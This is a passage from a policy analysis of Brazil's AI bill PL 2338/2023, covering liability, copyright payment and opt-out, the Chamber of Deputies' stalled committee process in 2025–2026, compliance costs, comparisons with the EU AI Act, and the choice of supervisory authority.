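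Companies can reasonably object that joint liability would make a careful deployer pay for a defect it had no means of finding. But the Senate's liability chapter also creates a problem for them, because two judges could apply different regimes to the same hiring program. That would leave in place much of the legal uncertainty that FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of Minas Gerais, blames on Brazil's lack of a specific AI law.

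Article 37 makes up for some of what victims lost. The judge must reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position to prove the case, or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. The reversal covers all the elements of liability, apparently including causation, which can be harder to prove than fault when the evidence is inside a model. The presumption in the 2023 text covered only fault, but it applied automatically.

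The EU has no general AI liability law either. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to help victims prove causation, then withdrew it in 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, imposes strict liability for defective software, including AI. It covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not discrimination, so an applicant in Lisbon who faced discrimination would have to rely on the GDPR and equality law.

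Article 36 of the bill refers to the Civil Code, so a proposed reform of the Code could change Brazil's AI liability rules soon after the bill became law, without any amendment to the bill. Slides published by the Senado Federal compare the bill with this reform, which has its own chapter on AI and civil liability.

### Copyright: disclosure, refusal and payment

In *Indicação 76/2026*, a note for the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers, Gandelman (2026) reproduces the copyright articles as the Senate passed them and warns that deputies are discussing deleting some or all of them. Article 62 requires developers to publish a summary of the protected works they used, subject to trade-secret protection. Article 64 lets copyright owners forbid the use of their works. Article 65 requires payment for works used in mining, training or development. Under Article 66, uses of a person's image or voice must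 respect the Civil Code's personality rights.

Creators had wanted more control than the bill gives them. In April 2024 a letter to senators published by Pro-Música Brasil (2024), the record industry's association, asked that data mining of protected works require prior authorisation. Brazilian copyright law normally requires this, but the law firm BMA notes that the bill departs from it by requiring payment even where the owner gave no permission. Owners would be paid without having to act, and could stop the use by objecting. If they object after training, the developer can still owe damages.

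EU law also lets owners opt out, but it does not entitle them to payment. Under Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining, including for profit, unless the owner has reserved the right. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy that complies with these reservations. The bill's disclosure duty is broader than the Act's requirement to summarise training data, because it applies to any developer that uses protected works.

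The bill does not specify how an owner should opt out. Jesus's *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023* proposed letting owners do so easily, work by work and by automated means, but Article 64 contains no such rule. This is a practical problem for owners such as photographers, who cannot write to every developer, and for developers, who cannot honour objections that their software cannot read.

Article 63 contains a narrow research exception. It lets research bodies, schools, museums, archives and libraries mine works without permission or payment if they have lawful access, have no commercial purpose and do not harm the owners' economic interests. Institutions connected to a commercial supplier of AI systems do not qualify. The wording also mentions shareholdings, so a university with a stake in an AI start-up might lose the exception. The EU has a comparable exception for research organisations and cultural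 institutions, and owners cannot opt out of it. European start-ups can use a separate, general mining exception, but a Brazilian start-up would have to pay.

The bill leaves the amount of payment open. Article 65 provides for direct or collective bargaining and names some relevant factors, such as the developer's size and how far the system's output competes with the originals. It sets no rate and no procedure for when talks fail. Only owners domiciled in Brazil, or in countries that give Brazilians an equivalent right, can claim, so a Portuguese novelist would get nothing at present. This restriction may be open to challenge under the Berne Convention, which Gandelman cites in defence of authors' rights, because the treaty generally requires countries to treat foreign authors like their own.

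The singer Marisa Monte, in *Carta ao Congresso brasileiro*, argues that developers pay for electricity, water, skilled labour and data centres, and asks why protected works should be the only input they get for free. News publishers also want payment, and the factor of competing output helps their case because a chatbot's summary of an article can replace a visit to the newspaper's site. The analogy with electricity is imperfect because one person's use of a song does not use it up. The analogy is stronger where a system's output replaces the work it was trained on.

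Technology firms reply that payment would drive model training abroad. An amendment published by the Senado Federal, also from Mecias de Jesus, would have let developers mine any work they had lawful access to, but Gomes rejected it. The amendment's wording on "computational data analysis" closely follows Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021, so opponents of the European-style bill also had a foreign model.

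In slides published by the Câmara dos Deputados, the Culture Ministry answers that a foreign company must respect Brazilian law to sell its products in Brazil, wherever it trained them. The aim is sensible, but the copyright articles contain no such rule, and copyright law usually applies only to copying within a country's borders. The closest rule is in Article 30, which lets developers market a general-purpose system with systemic risk only if its data was lawfully collected. Other developers could train abroad and dispute the payment. Most of the largest models are already trained outside Brazil, so the firms' warning applies mainly to Brazilian developers, who might have to pay while foreign competitors did not.

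The ministry also claims that the EU and Japan are restricting their mining exceptions to non-generative AI, but the EU directive makes no such distinction. Another presentation published by the Câmara dos Deputados defends Articles 64 and 65 more convincingly, arguing that if copyright owners can refuse, developers have a reason to negotiate and a licensing market can form. For that to happen, owners must be able to find out whose works a developer used, and Article 62 entitles them only to a summary.

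## The dispute in the Chamber of Deputies

On 20 May 2025, the Chamber set up a special committee to examine the bill in place of the permanent committees that would otherwise each report on it. Luísa Canziani chaired it, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro, of the Progressistas, became rapporteur. The committee's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) scheduled hearings from June to September, after which Ribeiro would write his report and the members would debate and vote on it.

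The hearings ended on schedule on 30 September. Regional seminars, which Canziani said would present successful uses of AI in Brazil, began on 10 October. They were still going on in late November, when the committee met in Fortaleza, as the Chamber's consultants Carneiro and Fernandes record in *Informação Técnica*. Ribeiro's report was due in December 2025, but he did not finish it in time.

### The missed vote of June 2026

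Hugo Motta, the Chamber's Speaker, wanted the committee to vote on the bill by 9 June 2026 and the full Chamber to vote by the end of the month (PB Agora, *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho*, 2026). On 9 June he ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro was still writing his report (O Dia, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, 2026) and because he wanted to talk to the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 9 June 2026). The Senate has the final say on this bill, so without an agreement deputies could vote for unpopular changes and then see senators remove them.

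By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reports that the bill was still under discussion on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached to it. As of early December 2026, the Chamber had not voted on the bill.

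The digital markets bill that the Chamber passed in early December is a separate competition measure, PL 4.675/2025. It would create a unit in Cade, the competition authority, to supervise companies with revenue above R$50 billion worldwide or R$5 billion in Brazil. Deputies had postponed that vote too, most recently on 24 November (Altoé, 2026, *Câmara adia novamente votação do projeto de lei de mercados digitais*).

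The present legislature ends on 31 January 2027. The Chamber shelves pending bills at that point, but its rules exempt those that came from the Senate, so PL 2338/2023 would survive. The special committee would be dissolved, and the new Chamber would have to appoint another one or take the bill straight to the floor, possibly with a different rapporteur.

### Who spoke at the hearings

Data Privacy Brasil, which wants a stronger bill, produced the most detailed account of the hearings, *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025). Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça followed all twelve sessions and summarised each speech in a spreadsheet. From July they checked their notes against the official minutes. They sorted the speakers into four groups by their affiliation on the attendance list, and compared the ideas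 raised with the Senate's final report to see which were new. They left out the first session, at which the members only voted on their work plan.

In the other eleven hearings, the private sector supplied an average of 33.1% of the speakers, government 27.7%, civil society 21.6% and the technical and scientific community 17.6%. The study reports 15% for the last group, but its own tables give 17.6%.

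How the study sorts speakers into groups matters more. It counts the heads of the record industry's association and the book publishers' union as civil society, though both bodies represent companies with money at stake in the copyright chapter. It lists Conexis, the telecoms operators' association, as private in one table and as civil society in another. Rodrigues and colleagues acknowledge that the line between civil society and business is open to dispute. Counting all three industry bodies as business would give companies 27 of roughly 72 speakers instead of 24. The government group includes an official from a British government programme as well as one from Rio's city hall.

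Civil society's presence varied widely by subject. It had no speakers at the three August hearings on competitiveness, infrastructure and regulatory sandboxes (schemes in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision), but supplied four of the five at the second copyright hearing. The study's list contains no trade union, although workers had lost more than most groups in the Senate. Attendance does not measure influence, and a deputy may have learned more from a private meeting than from any of these hearings.

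The study concludes that the hearings pointed to a Brazilian path, distinct from American self-regulation and from a more centralised European model. The European model is only partly centralised. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities enforce most of the AI Act, so the Senate's plan for several regulators departs less from it than the study suggests.

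### Three versions of the law

Data Privacy Brasil and Coalizão Direitos na Rede want to keep the Senate text and restore much of what senators removed. The study of the hearings disclaims any institutional position, but its conclusion argues that putting rights at the centre does not obstruct innovation and gives technological progress "legitimacy and social value". The coalition's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023), on the bill's original text, called for "active responsibility" from a system's conception and design onwards, because otherwise society risks endorsing structural discrimination.

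The rejected job applicant shows why timing matters to them. She can see her own result but not the results of ten thousand others, so she cannot tell whether the program marks down women with gaps in their employment. The company can find out, and it will check sooner if the law requires it to, whereas a right to complain afterwards helps people who already suspect something.

Companies and their associations want a lighter law. They object to what the study, summarizing the critics' speeches, calls "excessive rigidity". They argued that new duties would add costs, create technical problems and keep new developers out of the market. The CNI, Google and Meta, which Brasil de Fato had named as sources of resistance in the Senate, all sent speakers. So did Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud division and the software associations Brasscom and ABES. The study does not attribute the arguments to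 named speakers, so it does not show how far these firms agreed.

Their best argument is that compliance would weigh more heavily on small firms. A multinational can spread the cost of a compliance department over hundreds of products, while a start-up with one product in a listed field has to cover all its compliance costs from that product's sales. According to an article in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026), the text, if unchanged, could also undermine the predictability it is meant to provide. This complaint has some basis, since the bill requires firms to make "reasonable efforts" under rules that regulators have yet to write.

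Some proposals from business would bring the bill closer to the AI Act. Business speakers asked for a "safe harbour", under which a firm that follows international technical standards would count as compliant. The AI Act already does this with its harmonised standards. Other speakers wanted separate rules for foundation models and finished systems, which they compared to engines and cars. The AI Act also has separate rules for each.

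Ribeiro called for a "living law" on AI at a forum in Lisbon in June, during a panel on technological sovereignty and innovation (PB Agora, *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA*, 2026). During the election campaign, he argued that Brazil "cannot miss this opportunity" in the new digital economy (PB Agora, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*, 2026). He wants Congress to prioritise incentives for data centres but would keep them out of the AI bill (Sobreira, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*, 2026).

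There is a good case for letting regulators update the law. EU legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models while negotiating the AI Act, and they amended the Act two years after passing it. Brazil's Congress has taken more than three years over this bill, and if each amendment took as long, the rules would usually be written for the previous generation of systems.

"Living law" could describe very different texts. The Senate version already lets regulators add high-risk uses, set deadlines and issue guidelines, but it keeps the main duties in the statute. A thinner version would leave the duties themselves to later regulation. The columnist Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, alleges that the large technology companies want this thinner version, and that they aim to delay the vote for as long as possible, then strip the text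 of its substance and push the difficult subjects into regulation. His evidence is mostly about the digital markets bill, which industry associations opposed in letters distributed to deputies' offices. It does not show that Ribeiro shares the companies' aim. Ribeiro's report can be judged by whether companies would still have any duties if the regulator did nothing.

### The government as sponsor and user

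The federal government supports a general law. It sent Congress a companion bill on supervision, and its representatives joined experts in calling for rules that protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026). The government's leader in Congress defended the same combination in the Senate.

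Public bodies also use AI, and some of their speakers at the hearings made arguments somewhat similar to the companies'. They wanted the law to account for the difference between a small municipality and a well-equipped federal agency. One proposal would treat AI in public services as high-risk only where it is highly autonomous. Some business speakers and experts wanted the same rules for everyone, arguing that a patchwork creates legal uncertainty. An exemption for small municipalities would be hard to reconcile with the bill's purpose, because losing a benefit through a faulty program harms a family just as much in a small municipality.

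Congress is also working on narrower AI laws. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that in June the Chamber's science committee approved a consumer bill covering transparency duties, human review of automated decisions, data deletion and audits against discrimination. Another bill would govern AI in the public sector. Companies that hope to avoid duties by delaying PL 2338/2023 may end up facing several laws with different definitions.

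### What advance duties cost

Rodrigues and colleagues report the complaint about costs but give no estimate of them. The best-known figures come from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking conformity. Together, these costs are between 5% and 9% of the system's price. The Commission was defending its own proposal, so it had an interest in a low number.

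The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2021 that the EU AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a small firm deploying one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Its parent organisation takes money from technology companies, so it had an interest in a high estimate. CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the European Commission's figures, replied that the estimate treated the worst case, a company with no quality controls, as typical.

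Neither estimate applies well to Brazil. Both include the quality management and conformity checks that a product safety law requires, and the bill is not a product safety law. However, the bill requires more impact assessments than the AI Act, and Brazilian firms are on average smaller and poorer than European ones.

A useful Brazilian estimate would start with the number of systems that fall under Article 14, since most firms have few or none. The committee could then ask a sample of firms, including some small suppliers of hiring or education software, to draw up an impact assessment and record the hours it took. This would also give some idea of the benefit by showing how many firms found a fault they had not known about. The companies would have the better argument if most firms spent months on paperwork and found nothing, and the rights groups would have it if the assessments took a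 few weeks and regularly turned up discrimination.

### Exporters and the European market

Supporters of a European-style law often say it would help Brazilian firms sell in Europe. Data protection provides a precedent. In January 2026 the European Commission recognised Brazil's data protection as adequate, which lets companies transfer personal data from the EU to Brazil without special contracts or other safeguards. The LGPD's similarity to the GDPR made that decision much easier.

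The AI Act does not exempt companies because their home country has a similar law. It applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and it has no procedure for declaring a foreign AI law equivalent. A São Paulo firm that sells hiring software in Lisbon needs the European conformity assessment and CE mark whether or not Brazil passes this bill. An agreement between the EU and Brazil could allow Brazilian bodies to carry out some conformity assessments, but passing a similar law would not be enough to secure that agreement.

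The remaining benefit is less paperwork, because an exporter could use the same logs, test results and risk analysis for both laws if regulators asked for them in compatible forms. This would help firms that already export to Europe, but firms that sell only in Brazil would pay part of the cost. A fairly simple test of the claim would be to count how many Brazilian duties one exporter's European file satisfies.

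Following Europe closely may also cause Brazil trade problems with the United States. Leitão reports that twenty Republican members of the US Congress asked the White House to make Brazil's digital markets bill a priority in trade talks, and that President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on countries that tax American companies' digital services. Neither step concerned the AI bill, but Brazilian companies that export to the United States have reason to watch how the US government classifies it.

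### Europe postpones its own rules

Opponents of the European model gained an argument in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's main duties. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, were to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed on the delay in May 2026 and adopted it before that date. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The same package extended some of the relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones.

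The delay shows that the EU passed duties before it had the means to apply them. The technical standards that set out how to comply were late, and several member states had not appointed their authorities. The delay is weaker evidence against the duties themselves, because legislators kept the risk categories, the bans already in force and the duties on general-purpose models, and added new bans on abusive sexual images.

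The bill gives firms about two years to prepare for most duties, as the AI Act originally did. If it became law in early 2027, most duties would start in early 2029, over a year after the revised European date for recruitment software. Brazilian firms could therefore see how the first year of European enforcement went before their own duties began. The bill also depends less on technical standards than the AI Act does, because it does not use them as the main route to compliance.

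The bill depends on guidelines from the ANPD and the sectoral regulators, which could be as late as the European standards. The European Commission first proposed tying the start date to the arrival of standards, with a final deadline, but legislators chose fixed dates because companies could plan for them. The Chamber faces the same choice. A fixed date with a minimum period between the guidelines and the first fines would protect companies from unfinished rules without letting a slow regulator delay the law indefinitely.

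### Who would supervise

Under the Senate text, the ANPD would coordinate the SIA, in which the central bank, the telecoms agency Anatel and other regulators would apply the law in their own sectors. The hearings reopened the question of whether Brazil needs a new authority instead. Supporters of a new authority argued that existing bodies would be overloaded and their powers would overlap. Opponents answered that using existing bodies would be cheaper and legally safer.

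Three of the seven speakers at the hearing on governance came from the ANPD, the central bank and Anatel, whose own powers were under discussion. Two more represented the banks and insurers, which generally prefer to deal with their existing regulators.

The worry about overload is partly justified. The ANPD is a young authority that already enforces the LGPD, and in 2025 the government also made it responsible for enforcing a new law on children's safety online. But a new AI authority would have to recruit the same scarce specialists and would take years to reach full strength. The committee could compare the two options by asking each regulator how many high-risk systems it expects to supervise and how many of its staff could examine one.

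Overlap between regulators is a problem in either design. Suppose a bank uses the supermarket group's hiring program. The ANPD knows about automated decisions, but the bank is supervised by the central bank, which has no particular expertise in recruitment. Both regulators could claim the case, or each could leave it to the other. A short rule that assigned cases by how the system is used, and gave the ANPD a deadline to settle disagreements, would help applicants more than creating another institution.

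The executive's companion bill, which Jornal Empresas e Negócios describes as creating the SIA, addresses a constitutional weakness in PL 2338/2023. Under Article 61 of the Constitution, only the president may introduce bills that create federal executive bodies, and the Supreme Court has also struck down laws in which legislators gave such bodies new functions. The president's signature does not fix the defect. Because a senator introduced PL 2338/2023, a company facing a fine could argue that the ANPD never validly received the power to impose it. A bill from the president removes most of that risk.

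Bills from the president begin in the Chamber, so if the two bills move separately, the Chamber will have the final say on the supervisors, and the Senate on the duties they enforce. Each house could then delay the bill that the other wants. If the duties passed first, companies would have obligations but could challenge in court the regulator's authority to enforce them.
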